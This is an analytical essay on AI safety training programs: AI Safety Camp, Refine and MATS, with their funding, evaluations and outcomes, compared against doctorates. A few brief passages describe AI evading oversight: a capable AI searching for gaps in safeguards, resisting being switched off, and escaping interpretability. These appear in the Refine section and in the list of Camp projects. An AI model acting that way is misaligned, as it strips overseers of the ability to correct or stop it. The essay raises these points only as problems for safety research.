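In 2024 Alex Altair led a team on the agent structure problem. The problem is whether a system that reliably brings about an outcome in many different environments must contain something like a model of the world, a goal and a way of planning. A positive answer would give researchers a reason to look for those parts inside a capable AI system. It would also be a selection theorem, since it would derive structure from good performance.

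An easy counterexample is a system that looks up its actions in a giant table listing the right action for every possible history of observations. It would behave like a perfect agent without modeling or planning anything. But such a table is impossibly large. With one yes-or-no observation at each of 50 steps, there are already about a million billion complete histories. So the interesting systems are those with a short description, which can't store all the answers and presumably have to work some of them out.

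To turn this into a conjecture, a theorist has to specify which environments count, how well the system must do in them, and how short its description must be. The hardest part is defining what makes a program agent-like on the inside, because programmers can write the same procedure in many ways, some with no visible plan. Altair posted *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* on April 29, 2024, the day Linsefors announced that the camp had ended. The post was an attempt to state the problem, with the proof left for later.

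None of these three teams proved the kind of result it ultimately wanted. Steiner had already given a plausible reason why theory would go slowly at the camp. A short program with a fixed end date favors projects with predictable outcomes and discourages the "flailing around" that conceptual work needs. Steiner thought more supervision might not solve this, because nobody knows how long a mentor's ideas will take to work out either. Three and a half weeks' worth of work, spread over evenings and weekends, may be too little for a newcomer to do more than understand a question and improve it slightly.

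### How much of the camp is agent foundations?

AI Safety Camp's report on its 2025 edition lists three of 27 projects (11%) under the heading "Agent Foundations". Their teams were small, together filling 11 of roughly 170 places (about 6%), while one interpretability project had 23.

Abram Demski led the largest of the three, on his question about when one agent can trust another. It ran more like a short course than the usual camp project. Demski gave a talk nearly every week and also met each of his four students individually, about as often as he meets trainees at MATS. The students helped him revise a paper about the approach, and two of them became co-authors. He and two of the students were still meeting regularly after the camp. Demski's team at MIRI had closed the year before, and the camp gave him an easy way to find collaborators. The students got a senior theorist's attention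 without moving to Berkeley or giving up a job.

Johannes Mayer's team worked on how a system can efficiently learn patterns in simple artificial worlds. Matthias Mayer's team worked on factored space models, a mathematical framework for describing how variables depend on one another. The camp's report has only a sentence on each, so it is hard to judge how far they got.

AI Safety Camp (2025) announced 27 projects for 2026, of which only one (4%), Jobst Heitzig's, looks clearly like agent foundations. Heitzig proposed an agent that "softly" maximizes humans' long-term power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The agent would not need to know what people actually want, and it would have a reason to avoid taking power for itself. Two more projects are conceptual alignment research in a broader sense. One is about whether AI systems will keep struggling to act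 as coherent wholes, and the other is about whether they could escape people's attempts to understand them by inventing new architectures. Including these two brings the share back to 11%.

### Two appeals for money

The camp nearly closed in 2024. Some of its earlier grants had come from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The organizers froze the salaries of three staff and set aside $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded it back. Linsefors and Ellen then ran the 2024 edition as volunteers. On January 24, 2024, the camp published an appeal titled *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (AI Safety Camp, 2024).

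The organizers hoped for at least $28,000. They put the cost of a basic edition at $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two people for four months, and the cost of a normal one at $313,000, more than half of it for stipends. Donors gave $65,500 through the crowdfunding site Manifund, enough to keep the camp going. Applications for the next edition rose by 65% to 405, but the organizers had to appeal for money again in January 2025. They asked for $300,000 and raised about $45,000, and Linsefors took a break from organizing.

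### What Arb Research found

The organizers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to evaluate the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp.

Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and had published something since, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. This left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

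They also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, from about a tenth of those who had taken part. Four of the 24 said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, so these shares are probably too high. If none of the people who didn't reply had changed direction, the rate would be only 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. Assuming 100 participants a year, they calculated the cost of each new researcher:

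| Yearly budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Their headline range, $12,000 to $30,000, leaves out the best and worst cases. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 a year to support someone learning to do safety research. If the 1.6% figure is right, the camp's cost per researcher would be about $38,000 to $190,000.

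Arb had ties to the camp it was assessing. Its directors had attended, the organizers commented on a draft, and Gavin Leech, whom the assessment offers as a typical researcher produced by the camp, is one of Arb's founders. But Holton, who did the main analysis, had no connection with the camp and had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed. Even so, the eight people might well have entered the field without the camp, since everyone who applies is already interested in AI safety.

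Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate together. Leech replied that the main estimate used only the three online camps. But one of these, the sixth camp, was the edition with senior mentors, and none of the three used the current system of project leads. Arb therefore estimated the future cost of one format mostly from people who had gone through another. It also didn't separate theorists from other participants or try to judge the quality of their research.

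### Is the research any good?

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, replied to the 2024 appeal the next day, and his main concern was quality. Kwa thought there was an over 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down. Kwa argued that MATS had become more prestigious, so the camp presumably no longer attracted the best people. Of the papers the organizers listed, only two dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. Kwa also thought that a few researchers produce most of the value in any field, so the number of new researchers is a poor measure of success.

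Bushnaq, who had donated €5,000, pointed out that the list had only eight papers going back to 2018, so two recent ones were not much evidence of a decline. Ellen said the camp had never aimed at prestigious journals and had about 50 research outputs, including forum posts. Counting forum posts is fair for agent foundations, where a lot of serious work appears only on forums, but the total doesn't measure how good the posts are.

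Kwa examined one of them, the soft optimization team's report, and found it somewhat weaker and shorter than a post of Kwa's own that had taken nine person-weeks. Kwa guessed that the team had spent 24 person-weeks. A team member estimated 12 to 15, much of it spent learning the subject, and added that working part-time had been difficult. By either estimate, the report took more work than Kwa's post. This is an inefficient way to produce theory, though that reflects less badly on a program whose members are mostly there to learn.

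Linsefors defended the camp on those grounds. She agreed that its participants were less talented on average than those at MATS, and said this was deliberate. MATS can take only a few people, and hundreds of others are worth training, including some who can't leave their jobs. Some camp participants had later got into MATS, which she took as evidence that the camp finds people whom more selective programs miss at first. One participant from the previous edition had told her they regretted joining, but she regularly met others who said it had been very useful. Ryan Kidd of MATS added that some people had learned to lead research by running a camp project, a benefit Arb had left out.

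Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, assessed the 2023 edition for the Long-Term Future Fund by looking at its proposed projects and leads, and was unexcited by almost all of them. Habryka considered funding only the good teams, but found too few and recommended against a grant. To Habryka, the leads seemed markedly worse than in earlier years, so the success of earlier camps was no longer a good guide. Weak leads are a more serious problem than a short list of papers, because in the current format a team depends so heavily on its lead. Bushnaq disagreed about the trend, and after a quick look at the 2024 projects was surprised to find them no worse than those of 2022, even though established mentors had not proposed them.

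Habryka and Kwa also distrusted Ellen's judgment. Ellen argues that nobody can ever make a superhuman AI safe, and had shared another writer's arguments for this. Kwa thought those arguments were probably crankery, and that if alignment is impossible, it is probably for a different reason. Habryka thought stopping AI was a reasonable idea, but complained that Ellen's arguments for it made no sense and that Ellen stated false things very confidently. Linsefors replied that each organizer accepts projects independently, that Ellen handled the ones about stopping AI, and that most of the camp's projects were in her part of the program. When Linsefors left, Robert Kralisch, who had led a conceptual project in 2023, took over the technical and theoretical proposals.

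Even some satisfied leads wanted stricter screening. Chris Leong, who led a 2025 project on AI systems that give wise advice, said the camp had improved his research direction, but worried that newcomers would not learn to judge which research matters if the camp avoided making that judgment itself. Linsefors answered that every project already needed a sensible account of its impact. In its appeal for a 2027 edition, AI Safety Camp promised to examine the assumptions behind each proposal more rigorously. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, offered to match up to $90,000 in donations. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* had raised nothing on Manifund by late January 2026, with about six weeks left.

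## What was Refine, and why did it end after one cohort?

Like Linda Linsefors at AI Safety Camp, Adam Shimi wanted newcomers to follow their own ideas. But his goal for Refine was more demanding, because he wanted participants to leave with radically new research agendas and the ability to pursue them independently. Linsefors became one of Refine's five participants.

Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. Conjecture, an alignment startup less than a year old, hosted it with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Participants got free travel and housing, plus an advertised stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax. They did not have to work on Conjecture's or Shimi's research.

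Besides Linsefors, Shimi chose Paul Bricman, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake and Chin Ze Shen. Four of the five came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. According to Shimi, two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

### Why not learn from an established researcher?

Shimi's starting point was that no approach to alignment looked like a full solution. He considered many existing approaches "productive mistakes", wrong or incomplete ideas that other people can build on, but he doubted they would be enough, especially if powerful AI came soon.

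He then appealed to the history of science. He thought that when evidence about a problem is hard to get, the answer usually comes from many people's partial views, which someone may later combine, rather than from one genius who sees through the details. He recommended reading about chemical atomism as one example. John Dalton thought water had one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom, and chemists spent about fifty years trying different ways of counting atoms before they settled on H₂O.

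If alignment is like that, the field needs more people working on it from more directions. Shimi thought the usual training made this harder. Nearly every program for conceptual alignment researchers relied on established ones as mentors, and trainees picked up their mentors' ontological commitments, or assumptions about what the problem consists of. Someone who starts with Abram Demski may come to see alignment as a question of when one agent can trust another, while someone who starts with John Wentworth may see it as a question of finding human concepts inside an AI system. Either trainee could do original work but would find it hard to question their mentor's view of the problem, because they would no longer notice they were assuming it.

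Shimi called the MATS approach an "accelerated PhD" and thought it had this drawback. He said the same of the 2022 edition of AI Safety Camp, which he had been involved in. Newcomers who worked alone could avoid it, but they got almost no feedback, because even established researchers received little on the Alignment Forum, the field's main forum for research. Shimi also thought false beliefs about the entry requirements put people off. He said a good conceptual researcher doesn't have to know all the earlier work, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. This is very different from Demski's advice to applicants, partly because much conceptual alignment research outside agent foundations needs little mathematics.

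The step about ontological commitments is plausible, but Shimi gave no evidence that people with mentors turn out less original. Two of the researchers he held up as models, Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, developed their own agendas after early contact with MIRI. Hubinger had been an intern there, and Kosoy had attended one of its workshops. Early contact with an established group may make independent agendas less common, but it doesn't always prevent them.

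### A mentor without an agenda

Shimi instead proposed using generalist mentors, who understand the problem well enough to criticize almost any approach but do not teach one of their own. This would also leave established researchers free to do research. Shimi was Refine's only generalist mentor.

Shimi planned two weeks of reading and debate about the history and philosophy of science and about how anyone can gain knowledge of the alignment problem. Participants would then spend ten weeks repeating a cycle in which they proposed an idea, explored it, and discussed with Shimi what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If the idea still looked worth improving, they would work on the questions the discussion had raised. If not, they would write up what they had learned and start on something else. The program would end with a final write-up and help with finding grants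 or jobs.

Shimi occasionally held a "blog post day", when participants were supposed to publish something. They posted less on the second than on the first, but in *Refine's Second Blog Post Day* (2022) he was not worried, since those who published nothing had still done interesting research or reading. For the third, in September, he mainly wanted people to generate ideas and ask for feedback. According to *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (2022), he planned to emphasize clear writing much more in October. Shimi had decided not to judge participants during the program because he thought constant evaluation made people anxious.

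Five established alignment researchers, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth, Steve Byrnes and Ramana Kumar, agreed to look afterwards at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. This is in tension with Shimi's argument, because established researchers might be especially likely to dismiss a proposal that breaks with everyone's assumptions. But the program needed some outside check, and five people with different agendas would at least have different blind spots.

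### What happened to one engineer's idea

Chin Ze Shen had worked as an oil and gas engineer and had been reading about alignment for a year or two. After a week of readings and exercises at Refine, Chin wrote a post admitting to having missed the central difficulty until then. Oil and gas engineers list what can go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is, and take precautions. Chin had thought about AI in the same way, so human extinction had seemed like one improbable item among countless others. It became easier to take seriously once Chin pictured the AI as a person with immense power who pursues a goal and removes anything in the way.

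A week into the loop, Chin went back to engineering anyway. In *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* (2022), Chin asked whether the standard tools of industrial safety could help with AI. One of these is the bow-tie diagram, which has an accident, such as a gas leak, in the middle. Its possible causes, such as corrosion, go on the left, along with barriers that might prevent it, such as inspections. Its consequences, such as an explosion, go on the right, along with barriers that might limit them, such as an alarm.

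Another tool is the Swiss cheese model, in which every barrier has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If three independent barriers each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

Chin pointed out that engineers use these tools on bounded problems and that the tools might distract people from the hard part of alignment. The arithmetic of the Swiss cheese model shows one reason to worry. Unlike corrosion, a capable AI system might look for gaps in its safeguards, and a plan that gets it past one barrier may well get it past the rest. Chin therefore assumed that AI would improve slowly enough for people to learn from accidents, and offered the post as a productive mistake.

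For the third blog post day, Chin set this idea aside and tried to clarify the field's vocabulary. In *Levels of goals and alignment* (2022), Chin wrote about discussing "inner alignment" with people and learning much later that they had meant different things by it. Chin also completed an online course on machine-learning safety by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

Chin returned to the engineering idea in *Embedding safety in ML development* (2022), written with feedback from Shimi, Gietelink Oldenziel and Kosoy. Chin now claimed that to be dangerous, an AI system has to be misaligned, push hard toward some outcome, and have influence over the world. A misaligned system that pushes hard but has no influence is only a "sponge", and Chin put the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in this category.

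Chin fitted these ingredients into a bow-tie diagram and suggested barriers for each part, usually noting how the barrier fails. For example, a quantilizer would stop a system from optimizing too hard, but it is hard to say what fraction of its plans it should choose from. An off switch could limit the damage after something goes wrong, but a strong AI system would resist being switched off.

This is clearly better than the earlier post, which mostly described tools and wondered whether they might apply. The feedback presumably helped. But Chin took many of the ideas from a paper on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, and said that none of them were new and that they would not work against a very powerful AI. So Chin ended up close to an established agenda even without an established researcher as a mentor. People who avoid a mentor still learn the field from papers and courses,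 and they can pick up ontological commitments there too.

Chin's next post, *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* (2022), credits conversations during Refine with clearing up many confusions.

Among the other participants, Bricman collected six posts in *Hypothesis Subspace* from a series exploring alignment proposals, including one on tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones. Leake wrote about the order in which an improving AI system might gain various abilities, using an existing proposal of Kosoy's as the main example. One participant tried out a research support role and wrote nothing for the third blog post day.

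### None out of five

Shimi gave his verdict on November 24, 2022, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). The five participants had ended up as follows:

- Two were pursuing research bets of their own, meaning ideas promising enough to try for some months, but these were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still building a research bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means helping the field grow instead of doing the research oneself.
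- One wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

Judging only by his original target, Shimi scored the result 0 out of 5 and wrote that the pilot had failed. Few organizers are this blunt about their own programs, and his bluntness makes the rest of his account easier to trust.

Shimi was happy with much else about Refine. The participants had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, at least half of them by Bricman and Chin. They had become more productive and had met many other researchers. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions.

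I put little weight on the survey because it had only five respondents, and they were giving their opinion of the man's help directly to him, just after he had spent three months helping them.

 They also had no way of knowing how the alternative would have gone.

Shimi also reported that several alignment researchers thought the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end. In a footnote, he added that some participants had already been working in alignment and that there had been negative feedback. He gave the praise extra weight because people in the field are generally so negative. That is reasonable up to a point, but if criticism is dismissed as normal for the field, hardly any feedback could count against the program.

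It is unclear what happened to the five promised evaluations. Ruby and Bagiński's *Refine*, the Alignment Forum's page for the program, lists 15 posts, none of which is an outside evaluation. But the page includes only eight of the roughly 25 posts that participants wrote, so evaluations may also be missing from it. The evaluators may also have given their opinions privately. The public assessment of Refine comes essentially from Shimi.

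### What can five people show?

Shimi blamed the failure on "lack of optimization", meaning that he had not pursued his goal hard enough. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible, and for rationalists, who try to reason better. So the applicants were alike in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He noted that PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruits from other disciplines, had also had trouble with the social sciences.

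He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start conceptual alignment research immediately, could cope with the emotional and financial strain of working independently, generated their own ideas, and changed their minds after mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits, but all had at least one to improve.

His last complaint was about the program itself. Apart from giving feedback, he had mostly discussed two ideas of his own. He used "unbounded atomic optimization" to explain why alignment is hard. Roughly, an AI system could change the world without limit and in steps too large for anyone to interrupt. "Epistemological vigilance" means checking whether the assumptions scientists normally rely on still hold for alignment. So even as the generalist mentor, he taught a particular view of the problem. Shimi now thought participants should have started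 with explicit exercises, attempts to find flaws in models of alignment, and a quick tour of existing research. He had originally advertised a month of something similar, but the plan shrank to two weeks on epistemology, and the blog post days suggest that participants started the loop after about one week.

These explanations are all plausible, but the changes they suggest conflict. A linguist who has never read an alignment forum is unlikely to want to start conceptual alignment research immediately. Outsiders would also need a longer introduction to the field, and teaching them existing research could easily pass on the assumptions that Shimi hoped to avoid.

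A simple calculation shows how little the score of zero proves. Suppose each participant has a probability *p* of producing a radically new agenda, independently of the others. The chance that none of the five does so is (1 − *p*)⁵:

| Chance of success per participant | Chance that all five fail |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 45% | 5% |

The result is therefore good evidence against a success rate of 45% or more, but nobody should have expected a rate that high. It is quite compatible with a rate of 10%, which would have been impressive. At the advertised stipend, paying ten people for three months cost about $90,000, plus housing, travel and staff. That is cheap for an agenda comparable to Wentworth's or Kosoy's.

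Shimi also measured Refine's results within weeks of the program's end, when one participant was still developing a research bet. Wentworth thought it would take about a year to train researchers with skills like his own. Three months may have been too short, in which case better advertising and selection would not have helped much.

Refine also had no comparison group. A test of the argument about ontological commitments would give some applicants a generalist mentor and similar applicants an established one, then have judges compare the results without knowing who had which. Even a rough comparison was impossible at the time. When a reader asked Shimi for figures from MATS or similar programs, he knew of none. Nobody counted how many radically new agendas the trainees of established mentors produced, so Refine's failure to produce a new agenda is not evidence that those mentors would have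 done better.

### Why Shimi did not try again

Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of creating new researchers, because it left them to work out what would solve alignment. He thought that could be sensible if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas himself. But he led a team at Conjecture that studied why alignment is hard and how to deal with the difficulties, and he considered this work more fundamental and more neglected than training people. He also thought he was doing a worse job of field-building than most field-builders he knew.

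This is a good reason for Shimi to do something else, but it doesn't show that a second Refine under another organizer would have been a mistake. He admitted that properly pursuing the original goal would take more effort, and Conjecture announced no plans for another cohort.

Shimi's remaining reason for ending Refine was that MATS was doing a great job of increasing the amount of conceptual alignment research and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. When he first thought of Refine, most of the other programs did not exist or were not well established, and people outside America had nothing to attend in person. He had since given MATS's organizers material on productive mistakes and a short reading list on the history of science, and he believed they would use it in a future round. But MATS still placed trainees with established researchers, the practice he had designed Refine to avoid.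 When asked what MATS would not cover, Shimi named recruiting people from very different backgrounds, though he thought PIBBSS might manage that.

*AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) describes a later, related effort by others, an intensive retreat where participants mostly taught one another, with mentors available. It concentrated on the deepest difficulties of alignment and on "frame-finding", or looking for new ways to see the problem.

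## Which parts of a doctorate do these programs replace?

Adam Shimi meant "accelerated PhD" as a criticism of MATS, but it is also worth asking whether the description is accurate. A doctorate does many things for a student, and a program that lasts a few months can do some of them as well as a university can. Here is how a five-year doctorate compares with MATS on its terms for winter 2027, the 2026 edition of AI Safety Camp, and Refine:

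| | Doctorate | MATS theory stream | AI Safety Camp | Refine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Department and supervisor | Mentor, after screening by MATS | Project lead | Shimi |
| Pay | Modest, but for years | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | $1,000 in total for some team members | About $3,000 a month after tax, plus housing |
| Supervision | Often weekly | Usually weekly | Weekly team meeting with the lead | Frequent feedback from one generalist |
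| Time to learn | About 9,000 hours | About 480 hours, then an optional extension | About 140 hours | About 480 hours |
| Peers | Other students in the department | Shared office and housing | Small online team | Four other participants |
| Examination | Independent examiners | Research plan, then a talk or poster | Final presentation | Five researchers agreed to look at the work; outcome unclear |
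| Credential | Degree | No degree, but a name insiders know | None | None |
| Next job | Supervisor's contacts and references | Extension, career advice, contacts | Contacts | Help with grants and jobs |

MATS clearly replaces selection, and is probably stricter about it than most departments. The other rows need more explanation.

### Ten hours with a mentor, or two hundred

At 40 hours a week, a ten-week MATS program is 400 hours and a twelve-week one is 480. Suppose a doctoral student works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks a year and meets the supervisor for an hour in 40 of those weeks. Over five years, the student works 9,000 hours and spends 200 of them with the supervisor, or one hour in 45. A MATS trainee who sees a mentor for an hour a week, as Demski's trainees do, gets 10 hours in ten weeks, or one hour in 40. Trainees therefore get supervision at about the same rate as doctoral students,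 but a twentieth as much in total.

Supervision varies a lot between individual cases. *What I like about MATS and Research Management* gives the default MATS meeting as only 30 minutes a week, or 5 hours over ten weeks. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, written by someone who started and then quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, warns that doctoral students often work alone and may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in their topic. An agency theorist in an ordinary department would very likely have this problem. MATS can offer a mentor who works on the same question as the trainee, which for theory may be worth more than extra hours with someone else.

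The difference in total time is smaller for trainees who stay on. At 45 working weeks a year, a twelve-week program and a full year's extension come to about 2,300 hours, a quarter of a doctorate. MATS (2026) estimates that trainees as a group spend about 60% of their time at MATS in the extension phase. Mentors usually meet them less often during the extension, according to MATS's review of the April to July 2024 extension. Nearly all trainees in that group had wanted to stay because they felt their research had only just gained momentum after ten weeks.

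### What the extra years are for

Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organization FAR.AI, thinks that many people entering AI safety undervalue doctorates. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, gives his reasons, which concern "research leads", people who come up with research ideas, judge which ones are worth pursuing, and decide what to do when the results come in. Gleave thinks becoming one typically takes around five years.

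Gleave argues that people learn to judge ideas faster with a mentor. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell right away whether it is promising, so a student who brings in a new idea every week gets feedback weekly instead of twice a year. Eventually the student can predict what several good researchers would say about an idea, and why. Then the student starts to disagree with them, which Gleave regards as a sign of becoming a research lead. He considers an hour of mentoring every other week the minimum for most people, and even a 30-minute weekly meeting at MATS meets that standard for the length of the program.

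But ten weeks is too short for most of this. A trainee hears perhaps ten judgments about research ideas, mostly from one person, and rarely finds out whether they were right, because the ideas the mentor liked take much longer than that to succeed or fail. Gleave estimates that a doctoral student has time to try at least two ambitious agendas. Agent foundations gets very little feedback from experiments, and he points out that working without a mentor is a much bigger disadvantage in such fields.

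People who run short programs seem to agree that the work takes longer than their programs last. Dovetail, Alex Altair's agent foundations group, tells applicants to its 2026 fellowship that big results on its questions seem to take longer than ten weeks. It still requires a write-up at the end of the term because it considers this good practice. Wentworth estimates that training someone like himself would take a year, which is much shorter than Gleave's estimate but several times the length of the main MATS program.

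In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months. MATS wrote that foundational problems often require years of concentrated effort, and it offered one track to people who want a two-year research job "rather than a PhD or postdoc". Someone who did the main program, a year's extension and two years in the Residency would work about 5,900 hours, two thirds of the hours in a doctorate. That would be a serious alternative to a university, but a newcomer to theory can't plan on getting into the Residency. MATS will accept at most 30 residents a year, starting in early 2027, and it wants experienced researchers who already have a substantial body of work.

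### Pay and company

Money matters less to trainees than one might expect. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programs, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS had already cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023-24, after alumni said they would accept less.

A doctorate has the advantage of longer funding. Gleave says students can basically count on three to five years of it, and those with a relaxed supervisor can work on nearly anything. A MATS trainee has to apply for the extension within a few months of arriving, when a theorist may have nothing to show except a definition that might be wrong. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post by Gleave and colleagues, one commenter said that good research can be hard to do on successive grants of a few months each, but that longer grants are riskier for funders, who then have to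 select for people who can work without outside pressure.

MATS does much better at providing peers. In a survey answered by 72 alumni, 46% of those asked, 82% called their fellow trainees the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. 63% had met a research collaborator there. The survey results don't list theorists separately, and theorists may have found fewer people to work with because most trainees do experiments.

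But an agency theorist at a university could easily be the only one there. The field is so small that Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) expected about 35 people at the five-day agent foundations conference they announced for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University. Three or four other theory trainees in the same office would be more company than most departments could provide, though the camp and Refine offered less.

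### Who finds the mistakes?

A doctoral student's examiners read the whole thesis, question the student about it, and can refuse to pass it. None of the three programs does this. Trainees get feedback from their mentors, but a mentor is a bit like a supervisor who is also the examiner. MATS has acknowledged that some trainees hesitate to ask their mentors for help because the mentors also evaluate them.

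The mistakes that matter most in theoretical work are false steps in proofs and correct proofs about the wrong definition. The programs don't seem to have counted how often anyone catches either kind, so the following judgments are based on how each check works.

**Research plans.** Alumni and outside contractors graded the plans for the 2024 extension. By summer 2026, MATS was using double-blind review, in which reviewers and trainees don't know one another's names, for both the plan and the poster. Reviewers can't check a plan's proofs for errors because the proofs haven't been written yet. They might notice that a definition is pointless, but only if they know the subject well.

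One alumnus said the talk trainees give lasts five minutes, and complained that preparing it and the research proposal took quite a bit of time away from research. Five minutes is too short for anyone to check a difficult proof. A poster lets a specialist ask why the trainee defined an agent in a particular way, though a specialist may not stop to look at it.

Forum commenters can be excellent at finding bad definitions. AIXI Labs, a new safety organization, studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its founders wrote that real AI agents trained over long periods will become more like AIXI as they become more powerful. One commenter objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because developers use reward as a signal to get the behavior they want and change their methods when it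 doesn't work, while AIXI pursues the reward itself. Someone checking AIXI's mathematics line by line would not have found this problem.

Still, nobody has to comment, and Shimi had found that even established researchers got little feedback on the Alignment Forum. A long proof is especially easy to skip. The readers also tend to have similar backgrounds. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, people can join the Alignment Forum only after gaining "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

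**Workshop and conference papers** are the closest substitute for examination, because their reviewers are independent of the mentor and can reject the work. MATS says in one part of its review that about 57% of the 2024 extension group published a peer-reviewed paper, but in another part it gives 57% as the share among the three quarters who published anything, which would be only 43% of the group. Either figure is good for a few months' work, but it covers all trainees, most of whom do experiments. Among alumni in the earlier survey, the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

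Transformer reports that overworked peer reviewers in computer science increasingly leave their reviews to ChatGPT. It also describes a 2023 post by David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, about why safety researchers outside universities don't submit papers. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they were too busy, and that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, a skill a doctorate would have taught them.

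University examiners who are good mathematicians would probably find a false step in an agent foundations thesis, but if they had never thought about the subject, they might pass a thesis full of correct theorems about the wrong definition. A few interested experts on a forum may well be better at catching that kind of mistake.

### Being known instead of having a degree

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that employers in machine learning and AI safety care about good work, not degrees. It cites the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, who have no graduate degrees. MATS served as a credential for some of its alumni. When MATS asked them how the program had helped them in hiring, 38% said it had given them something employers could recognize.

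But someone still has to judge whether an applicant is any good, which is hard for theory because there may be no code or experimental results to look at. Altair told Transformer that when he chose people for Dovetail, it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "literally a random person from the internet". That is understandable in a tiny organization, but it means that people get ahead partly by meeting the right researchers, and a short program is a good way to meet them. Outside the field, a theorist who wants to become a professor still needs the doctorate.

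Neither route reliably leads to a job where a theorist can pursue their own research agenda. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who was already a research lead, found the options after a doctorate so unattractive that they were considering leaving AI safety for a while. They wanted someone to found an organization like an academic department that would hire research leads without asking them to adopt its agenda.

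### Does a theorist need a doctorate?

The main argument against a doctorate is that it takes too long. Gleave accepts that five years of training looks unattractive to someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years. If that change is ten years away, he says, they would still have about five years to use the training. A commenter replied that "within ten years" could mean next year.

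Suppose transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years, and is equally likely to arrive in any given year if it hasn't already. The chance that it arrives before a five-year doctorate is finished is then 29%. Someone who starts useful research only after the doctorate can expect 71% as much time for it as someone who starts now, so the doctorate is worthwhile if it makes their research more than 1.4 times as valuable. Another commenter thought a factor of three was plausible, because a small share of research accounts for most of the value.

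With shorter forecasts, the doctorate has to do much more:

| Even chance of transformative AI within | Chance it arrives during the doctorate | How much better the research must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 29% | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | 50% | 2 times |
| 3 years | 69% | 3.2 times |

This is too harsh on doctorates whose students do useful alignment research, as several commenters said, but it is about right for someone who spends five years on an unrelated subject. That person's choice depends mainly on how soon they expect transformative AI.

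Other critics doubt that doctorates teach the right things. One commenter under Gleave's post said many doctorates teach bad methods and a style of writing meant to sound clever. Another, with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programs. Gleave agreed that students should avoid bad supervisors, but said a doctorate drills in basic habits, such as repeating experiments and reporting how uncertain the results are. He said these habits are often missing from the work of people in AI safety without such training.

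The case against doctorates is weaker for agency theorists than for most people in AI safety. Theorists don't repeat experiments, and the common complaint that university students can't get enough computing power or access to the most advanced models doesn't apply to them. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* makes that complaint, but concedes that people doing fundamental research shouldn't expect anyone to use their results soon. It also lists research taste, the ability to come up with good ideas and recognize bad ones, among the good reasons to do a doctorate.

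Gleave admits that a doctorate does very little to teach students whether a result would matter for safety, unless other people in the program care about alignment. A future agency theorist can get years of practice at proving things in a mathematics department, but probably won't find anyone there who can say which things are worth proving. A good MATS mentor can say that, but can't provide years of practice. Theorists who have time for both would do best to get both.

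### People who do both

Many trainees combine MATS with a doctorate. Of the 72 alumni who answered the MATS survey, about 14 (20%) held a doctorate. In the winter 2023-24 program, 10% of trainees held one, and another 48% were studying for a degree of some kind. One alumnus had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and was continuing research begun at MATS. One person had paused a doctorate to join Anthropic, and another said that leaving to do unrelated work at MATS had slightly hurt relations with their supervisor.

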